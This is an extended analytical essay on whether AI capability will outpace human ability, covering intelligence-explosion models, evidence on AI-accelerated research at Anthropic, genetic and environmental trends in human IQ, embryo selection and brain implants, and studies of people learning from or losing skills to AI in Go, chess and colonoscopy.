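In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such work would also be better at designing machines. He thought that an intelligence explosion would then be certain, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. His argument also requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. If each improvement makes a machine twice as good at research but makes the next improvement four times as hard to find, progress slows instead of accelerating.

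Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this condition as a number, r, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software capability means roughly how much useful thinking a fixed stock of chips can do. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as capable.

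While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more research per day. Software capability S is proportional to R^r, where R is cumulative research effort, and R grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of software capability therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling is faster than the last. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, doublings slow down.

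Suppose that the first doubling after AI takes over takes a year, and that the number of chips stays fixed:

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

With r at 2, each doubling comes so much sooner than the last that the formula gives infinite capability after 41 months. This is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth first. With r at 1.2, growth still accelerates, but hardly anyone would call the first few years an explosion. Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But r is hard to estimate, and it could start above 1 and fall below it as researchers use up the easier improvements.

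### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI has not yet taken over AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and states that the company has not reached that point. OpenAI likewise describes people as central to its research. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

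METR compared AI models with people on the NanoGPT speedrun by giving six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be random noise. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people had been spending about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The models were therefore poor value at that budget, but the record they started from was already highly optimised, and stronger models have appeared since.

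The most thorough evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal test scores, training data records and staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the main measurement behind this conclusion, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

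According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The timing is consistent with this, since the faster pace began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. By August, Claude was also doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Anthropic was also using more computing power every year, but METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

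Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes could give others "a road map" for going faster. If he is right, just describing these methods could help rival companies bring the same innovations to their own machines.

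The philosopher Toby Ord has a lower estimate, also reported by 80,000 Hours. One of the models compared, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. That may be true, but readers would have to trust METR on the point in dispute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has doubts of its own. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

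Estimates for individual researchers are higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model considered themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. These answers came from informal polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

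A company can do much of its work twelve times as fast and still advance only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work of improving a model twelve times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 45% would remain, and progress would be only 2.2 times as fast. Progress can get much faster than that only if AI takes over a larger share of the work.

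### Why growth might slow

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He considers the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. The first premise of the argument about control is the more modest claim that machines improve fast through innovation. Even if Thorstad is right about the explosion, machines could still overtake people at a steady pace, with people doing much of the research.

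One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion. Over the four decades the study covers, density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chip density was about 5 by Eth and Davidson's definition. It may be lower for software, but Thorstad's evidence does not show that it is below 1.

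Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement, for example in chess. But chess improvement is measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. His objection is more persuasive for abilities that have no such scale, where nobody knows whether a thousand times more computation makes a machine a thousand times better.

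The need to run experiments may slow research more than a shortage of ideas does. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster must still wait for training runs to finish and share chips with everyone else. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps only if small experiments are a good guide to how large models will behave. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test whether research labour can substitute for computing power. In their basic model, it readily could. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the two became complements, and extra labour was of little use without extra chips. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power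 or data would be a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident.

Over longer periods, chip factories and power stations could become the constraint, because they take years to build however clever their designers are. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., Epoch, 2024) estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity and chip manufacturing among the tightest limits. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so such a run would be more than 2,000 times larger. Thorstad is right that physical limits must eventually end any exponential growth, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so those limits do not seem to rule out machines with human ability.

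## How fast unaided human ability changes

The argument's second premise is that human ability changes slowly. Most of the evidence comes from IQ tests, which compare people on puzzles, vocabulary and arithmetic. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ tests measure only a narrow range of abilities, but no other record of ability covers as many people over as long a period.

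### The breeder's equation

Geneticists and farmers predict how selection will change a trait in the next generation with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

*An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) defines S as the average of a trait among the individuals who become parents minus the average for their whole generation. R is the average among their offspring minus that same generation's average. The heritability, h², is roughly the share of the differences between individuals that parents pass on through their genes.

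If the heritability of IQ is 0.5 and parents, weighted by number of children, average one point above their generation, their children will average half a point above it. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so average IQ would rise by about 0.2 points a decade. Even this takes a fair amount of selection, since people with an IQ of 115 would need to have about 7% more children than people with an IQ of 100. Cattle breeders get faster results because they let only the best few animals reproduce. If only the top half of people on IQ tests had children, the next generation would gain about six points, but no society does anything like that.

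A different heritability would not change the gain in the example much. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* reports twin-study estimates of the heritability of cognitive ability of about 0.2 in infancy and 0.6 in adulthood, while the estimate from common genetic variants alone is only 0.20 in adults. Across that range, the gain is between 0.2 and 0.6 points per generation.

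### Selection in Iceland

The breeder's equation works well only if the trait itself affects how many children people have. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) avoids this assumption by measuring selection on the genes directly. Many genetic variants are each slightly more common in people who stay longer in school. The paper combines about 620,000 genetic markers into a polygenic score, a weighted sum that predicts a trait from DNA. The score accounts for only 3.74% of the differences in schooling, but Iceland's nearly complete family records made it possible to compare the scores of 109,120 people with the number of children they had.

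Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer, mainly because people with high scores started families later. A mother passes on half her genes, so halving the figure for women and dividing it by the average of 2.84 children gives a fall of 0.015 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.005 per decade. Adding the fathers' contribution and the effect of later births brings the total to about 0.010 per decade. The actual scores of Icelanders born since 1940 fell by 0.012 per decade, which is reasonably close to this estimate.

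In a smaller group who had taken IQ tests, each standard deviation of the genetic score was associated with 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline amounts to 0.038 points per decade, or less than half a point per century. Kong and colleagues also estimate a much larger decline of 0.30 points per decade for all the genes that affect schooling, including those the score misses. This estimate assumes that the missing genes affect fertility and IQ in the same way as the measured ones. The team tested part of this assumption by building a weaker score from less data, and its decline was slower by the amount their method predicts. The larger estimate is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured that decline directly.

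The Icelandic men show how the breeder's equation can mislead. Men with more schooling had about as many children as other men, or slightly more, so the equation would predict no change or a small rise in schooling. But men with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children, which lowered the average score.

Selection on education also differs between countries and between the sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection ran in opposite directions for men and women, as several Nordic studies had also found. In a Wisconsin study, a genetic predisposition for education reduced the number of children only among men, whereas in Iceland the effect was stronger among women. Projecting the Icelandic decline into the future or onto other countries is therefore risky. None of these studies suggests that natural selection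 is raising human ability nearly as fast as machines improve.

### Ten thousand years of selection

Human evolution continues and may have accelerated. In 2007, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks and other researchers argued that it had sped up over the past 40,000 years, because farming and migration created new pressures and larger populations produced more useful mutations. Hawks explains in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that a large study of ancient DNA now supports this. For that study, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the DNA of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, along with 6,438 modern ones. They looked for variants that had become steadily more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain, and found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the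 genome.

They also calculated polygenic scores for the ancient people. Over ten thousand years, the score that predicts results on intelligence tests today rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. If a standard deviation of the intelligence score corresponds to about as many IQ points as a standard deviation of the Icelandic score, the rise comes to roughly three points in ten thousand years, although genes that the score misses could have added more. The schooling score rose about sixteen times more slowly than the Icelandic one fell in the twentieth century.

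Akbari and colleagues do not claim that ancient people became more intelligent. Nobody went to school or took tests for most of that time, and the variants linked to schooling overlap heavily with variants linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on something else. They found no sign of selection on the variants linked to brain volume. Hawks adds that a polygenic score depends on which variants people tend to inherit together, and that these patterns change over time, so a score built from living people may not work for a Bronze Age farmer. The team found the same genetic trend for schooling when they used variants identified in East Asia, and weaker evidence when they used comparisons within families, which makes it unlikely that migration within Europe produced the result. The genetic trend is probably real, but what it means for ability is very uncertain.

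### The Flynn effect

IQ scores have changed far faster than selection could change them. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or three points per decade. Researchers have since found similar gains in many other countries, and the trend is now called the Flynn effect. If selection had produced these gains with a heritability of 0.5, parents would have had to average more than 16 points above their generation, which means that only about the top third of scorers could have had children.

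A highly heritable trait can still change quickly when conditions change. In a well-fed population, for example, most differences in height come from genes, yet Europeans grew about ten centimetres taller over the century before 1980, largely because their food and health improved. Heritability describes why people living under similar conditions differ, and it does not limit how much new conditions can change them all. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* gives the usual explanations for rising IQ scores as better schooling, medical care and nutrition before and around birth.

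*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) puts the worldwide gain in IQ scores between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 points. By modern standards, the average person in 1909 would have scored about 70, low enough to raise the question of an intellectual disability if IQ tests measured intelligence perfectly. Flynn rejected that conclusion. He thought that school and modern work had taught people to reason about abstract categories, which the tests reward. The gain is therefore a real improvement at these tasks, but a poor measure of how much more capable people are in general.

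Scores have since begun to fall in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Some researchers attributed the declines to genes. They argued that less able people were having more children, and that improvements in schooling and health had hidden the effect on scores until those improvements stopped. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports this as one proposed explanation for the decline among Finnish conscripts.

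The Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested the genetic explanation in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Norway tested nearly all its young men for military service, and the economists could match the scores of those born between 1962 and 1991 with family records. The average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989, according to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*.

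Bratsberg and Rogeberg's test compares brothers. If less able parents are having more children, the average falls because the mix of families changes. But full brothers draw their genes at random from the same two parents, so younger brothers should not, on average, get worse genes than older ones. A genetic decline should therefore appear between families but not within them. The trend was almost the same in both. Within families, scores rose by 0.20 points a year up to 1975 and then fell by 0.33 a year, compared with a rise of 0.18 and a fall of 0.34 across families.

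The close match depends on some statistical adjustments. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) explain in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that a simpler method also found a clear rise and fall among brothers, but the fall was substantially smaller than the one between families. The two matched only after the economists adjusted for changes in how parents raise younger sons, for the tendency of a high scorer's brothers to score closer to average, and for missing scores. More men lacked scores in later years, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. The adjustments seem reasonable, and even the simpler method's results rule out a purely genetic explanation. Immigration is also hard to blame, because the study included only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents. The economists did not identify which environmental change was responsible.

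Researchers also dispute whether general ability has changed at all. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) separately analysed the three parts of the Norwegian test, unchanged since 1954. The rise came mostly from visual puzzles and the fall mostly from vocabulary and arithmetic. The researchers found that neither reflected a change in general mental ability. An old vocabulary test gets harder as its words go out of use, and young people who always have a calculator may get slower at arithmetic.

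Oberleiter and colleagues compared three large samples of German fifteen-year-olds and found that their scores on puzzles testing reasoning with figures fell by about five IQ points between 2012 and 2022. Most of the drop came before 2018, when the test moved from paper to computer. The researchers checked that no question had become unusually hard compared with the others, but that check would miss a change that made every question slightly harder. Part of the decline may therefore come from the new format.

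### Learning within a lifetime

Individuals can also become more capable within their lifetimes. In a 2018 analysis that combined studies of more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each additional year of education raised IQ by one to five points. People who train as surgeons or translators also gain skills that IQ tests hardly measure. Inherited traits change only across generations, but measured ability can rise or fall by several points in two decades while genes stay almost the same, so Hawking was only partly right that "slow biological evolution" limits human beings.

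This correction weakens the argument about control less than it might seem to. Schooling and nutrition have their largest effects on the young, so a reform that begins today will take fifteen or twenty years to produce more capable adults. At its usual pace, the Flynn effect raises test scores by only a fifth of a standard deviation per decade, while the time horizons of the best AI agents have recently been doubling every few months. The two measures have no common unit, but in the overtaking model, even doubling the human growth rate barely delayed the point at which machines overtook humans. The second premise still holds if it means that unaided human ability changes much more slowly than machine capability, rather than that it cannot change within a lifetime.

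### Hawking's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

In 2001, thirteen years before his BBC interview, Hawking suggested two ways to keep up with machines. People could use genetic engineering to make human DNA more complex and so increase intelligence, or they could connect brains directly to computers, so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence instead of opposing it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), welcomed the connection to computers but called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow". He argued that machines would pass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up. Altering the genes of adults would not help enough either, he wrote, because electronic circuits are 100 million times faster than the brain's, and a brain built from DNA has no port for downloading knowledge.

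Kurzweil's comparison of circuits is weaker than his point about timing. Nerve cells are slow, but billions work at once, and the speed of the parts does not determine how well the whole thinks. He also assumed that engineers would copy the brain's workings within thirty years, whereas today's language models were trained mostly on text. But his timing has held up well. A child conceived when he wrote would be twenty-four now, and AI agents already do two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects at least as well as professionals.

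Embryo selection is the most developed version of Hawking's genetic proposal. In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos, and a laboratory can calculate a polygenic score for each one before the parents choose which to implant. Nobody alters any DNA. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much IQ this could add. The expected gain is

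G = i × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos from the same parents, and i is how many standard deviations the best available embryo will be above their average. Shulman and Bostrom set σ at 7.5 points, which assumes that a DNA test can detect all the relevant genetic differences, but real tests detect far less. Half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families, so a test score that explains 4% of the variance in IQ gives a σ of 15 × √(0.04/2), or about 2.1 points.

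| Embryos to choose from | i | Gain with σ = 7.5 | Gain with σ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 5.3 points |

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a similar average gain, about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. Scores have since improved, and in 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics was offering couples an average gain of more than six points from ten embryos. By the same formula, that gain requires a score more than three times as informative as the one in the table. Many patients do not have ten healthy embryos. Some of a score's predictive power also comes from the effect of the parents' genes on the home they provide, which is the same for every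 embryo and so does not help in choosing between them. In the United States, IVF accounts for only about one birth in forty. If all those children gained 2.5 points, the average for their generation would rise by about 0.06 points.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a method that could select embryos over several generations without waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use them to make new embryos, and repeat the process in the laboratory. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 IQ points, with diminishing returns. Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but not in humans. Even if the method worked, the resulting child would still need about twenty years to grow up, so Kurzweil's objection would still apply.

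Gene editing, which changes DNA directly, has made more progress in medicine. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that uses the editing tool CRISPR on a patient's own blood stem cells. But sickle-cell disease comes from a fault in a single gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants. In Iceland, the strongest single variant explained only 0.10% of the differences in schooling, which is about two months of school per copy if the variant is common. A large gain in intelligence would require hundreds of accurate edits, and geneticists often don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect. Editing embryos also risks unintended changes that the child would pass on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison after announcing in 2018 the first gene-edited babies, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV.

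Brain implants don't require waiting for a child to grow up, but so far they mainly restore lost abilities. In 2023 a Stanford University team used electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to let her produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. By September 2025 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had put its device in about a dozen people, who use it to control computers with their thoughts. Hawking's late essay *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* compares using electrodes outside the skull to looking through frosted glass, and notes that implants work better but risk infection. He hoped that a brain connected to the internet would have all of Wikipedia as a resource.

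A faster connection between brain and computer may not help much if the brain itself limits the speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about ten bits per second, even in skilled tasks such as typing, although their senses take in far more. If that estimate is right, someone with an implant could look things up without a keyboard but would take in an article no faster than by reading it.

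Kurzweil expected to overcome such limits with nanobots, microscopic robots that would communicate with neurons throughout the brain and add trillions of new connections. Nothing like this exists. Even with nanobots, he thought people would keep pace only until about the middle of the century, because the artificial part of their minds would keep growing until the biological part was trivial. On his account, then, people would keep up with machines only by letting machines do nearly all of their thinking. He did not regard this as defeat, since he saw the machines as a product of human intelligence and the next step of the same civilisation.

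## Tools, culture and AI assistance as ways for people to keep up

Kurzweil's idea that machines belong to humanity is older than the computer. Butler put forward a version of it in *Lucubratio Ebria*, published in *The Press* on 29 July 1865. In it he corrects "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, for expecting machines to triumph over mankind. He argues that machines are limbs that people add to their bodies, and that every invention is another limb.

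If he is right, the third premise should compare machines with people who have machines to help them, rather than with unaided people, whom machines may well overtake.

### Machines as limbs

Butler begins with a monkey that learned to carry a stick. Until then, he writes, no animal had altered its limbs on purpose, because natural selection had shaped them by chance over millions of years. In his account, the stick helped the monkey's descendants walk upright and beat their younger brothers, and it eventually became a lever. Butler had treated the lever as the ancestor of all machines in 1863, but in 1865 he treats it as an extension of the human arm. He has no new facts about levers and has only changed what he counts as part of a person.

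Butler treats tools as extra limbs. His Englishman of 1865 has an umbrella, a watch and a knife, and his memory "goes in a pocket-book". A railway train is, for Butler, a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He thinks people inherit these limbs from their society, much as they inherit hands from their parents, and that without them humanity would advance "no faster than other animals advance". As evidence, he claims that the Chinese had stopped inventing and that their civilisation had become as fixed as that of the ants, but this was a common Victorian prejudice and bad history.

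### How fast culture changes

Anthropologists now call this second inheritance cumulative culture. People learn a technique from others, improve it and pass it on, so each generation starts from knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. Culture ought to change faster than bodies, because people can improve a tool deliberately and copy it from anyone, including people their own age. But Perreault (2012) pointed out in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* that the evidence for this was anecdotal, and set out to measure how fast culture changes.

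Perreault, an archaeologist, collected 573 rates of change in human artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the width of clay-pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. For both he used the same formula:

rate = |ln(x₂/x₁)| / Δt

x₁ and x₂ are the average size at the beginning and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Cultural and biological change both look faster over short periods, because over long periods a trait often grows and then shrinks again. Perreault therefore compared artefacts and animals over equal periods. In one year, a typical artefact measurement changes by just over 2% and a typical animal measurement by just under 1.5%, so culture is about 1.5 times as fast. Over a thousand years the changes are 42% and 6%, and culture is 5.7 times as fast. Culture also changed faster when he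 measured change per generation, counting a human generation as twenty years.

Perreault's study supports Butler's claim that tools free people from the pace of biology, though the advantage is smaller than one might expect. The study probably understates that advantage. Changes in size are a poor measure of changes in usefulness, since a narrower pipe stem isn't a better one, and the sample may miss abrupt changes because archaeologists cannot easily tell them from the arrival of a new population. Perreault doubts that the figures apply to institutions or information technology.

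Even a much higher figure would not settle whether people can keep up with AI, because AI is itself a product of cumulative culture. If an AI system counts as part of humanity, its progress is human progress and nobody is falling behind. If it doesn't, people have to keep up by using the rest of their culture, which has no record of doubling its abilities every few months.

### When a tool is part of a mind

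The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for counting tools as part of a person in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook where he writes whatever he needs to remember. Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, and he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Other philosophers, notably Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that a close connection to a thinking process does not make the notebook part of that process.

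People who disagree about this can still learn from the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure this condition was necessary.

An AI system that suggests a diagnosis can meet the first two conditions. It fails the last because the doctor has never considered the answer before it appears on the screen. In that respect, the suggestion is more like a colleague's opinion than a memory. The condition of automatic trust makes the comparison uncomfortable. By this account, a doctor who trusted the system as Otto trusts his notebook would have made it part of her mind, but she would no longer be judging its answers.

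### What Go players learned from machines

Machines might also help people keep up by teaching them to perform better on their own. The best evidence comes from the board game Go, because its professionals have recorded their moves for centuries. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and free programs of similar strength followed.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after each human move and after the move it would have chosen, and the difference shows how much the human move gave away. After AlphaGo, the average move improved by about 0.6 percentage points, which over thirty moves would add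 up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who had not improved. Moves that nobody had played before in the same position improved more than familiar ones, and the researchers ran tests to check that players had not simply memorised the program's choices.

Every professional could watch AlphaGo at the same time, so this comparison has no control group, and Shin and colleagues are cautious about the cause. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in which Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the timing of the improvement suggests that the programs played a part. According to the same review, a study by Choi and others found that the quality of play was fairly stable until a strong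 free program came out in early 2017. That study, which covered nearly 750,000 moves according to University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, also found that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

How the players learned seems to matter. An earlier analysis, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that people's decisions improved when they could observe the AI's reasoning. The free programs let players do this, because they could try a move and see how the program would respond.

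*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between people since 1600 and found that AI disturbed the choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The early twentieth century had brought a much greater burst of new openings. Beheim concentrated on the first moves, so players could have improved their later moves without affecting his results. More importantly for the third premise, the gain that Choi and others measured levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and after that people went back to improving slowly.

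### Lessons from AlphaZero

Chess players have had strong computer opponents for longer, but the effect on their play is less obvious. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of a modern engine. The accuracy of the top twenty players rose along with the strength of the best available engine, with a correlation of 0.75. This is limited evidence that engines caused the improvement, since any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. Only the best players under twenty improved suddenly, around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s, which learn from experience, had no clear effect on the top players by 2021, even though Magnus Carlsen called one of them, AlphaZero, his hero.

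AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so its play may rely on ideas that no person knows. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that explained its choice of one plan over another. They kept a pattern only if training on examples of it made an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero play better, and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The first requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

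The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, all without an explanation in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a poor exchange by ordinary standards, to gain a lasting positional advantage.

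Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, though players at that level already do so. The study does show that the best players in the world can probably still learn from a machine, but that the teaching takes a lot of work and has to be selective.

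Such lessons haven't made people as strong as engines. The best engines matched the highest human ratings between 2002 and 2006, according to Bilalić and colleagues, and are now hundreds of points ahead. Outside games, there is even less evidence. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, published in August 2026, describes games as a rare example so far of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems.

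### Whether doctors lose skills to AI

If tools shape their users, they can also weaken them. The website Critical Posthumanism notes that both sides in *Erewhon* agree that tools shape people, since even the writer who wants to destroy the machines holds that they have made man as much as man has made them. The writer who defends machines as limbs fears that an easier life might leave the human body "purely rudimentary". Researchers have begun to look for a milder form of this decline, called deskilling, among doctors who work with AI.

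Much of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. In trials, this rate has gone up when doctors use AI software that analyses the video and draws a box around anything suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial, found rates of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without.

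Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' unaided ability changed after four Polish centres introduced AI for some of their colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI, according to Fortune (2025).

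A before-and-after study cannot show that AI caused the drop, because anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused it. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the doctors also became busier. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and tired doctors may miss more. Comparing them with doctors who had no AI during the same months would have separated the effect of AI from general changes over time. Scimex reports that the authors acknowledged the limits of an observational study and called for more research.

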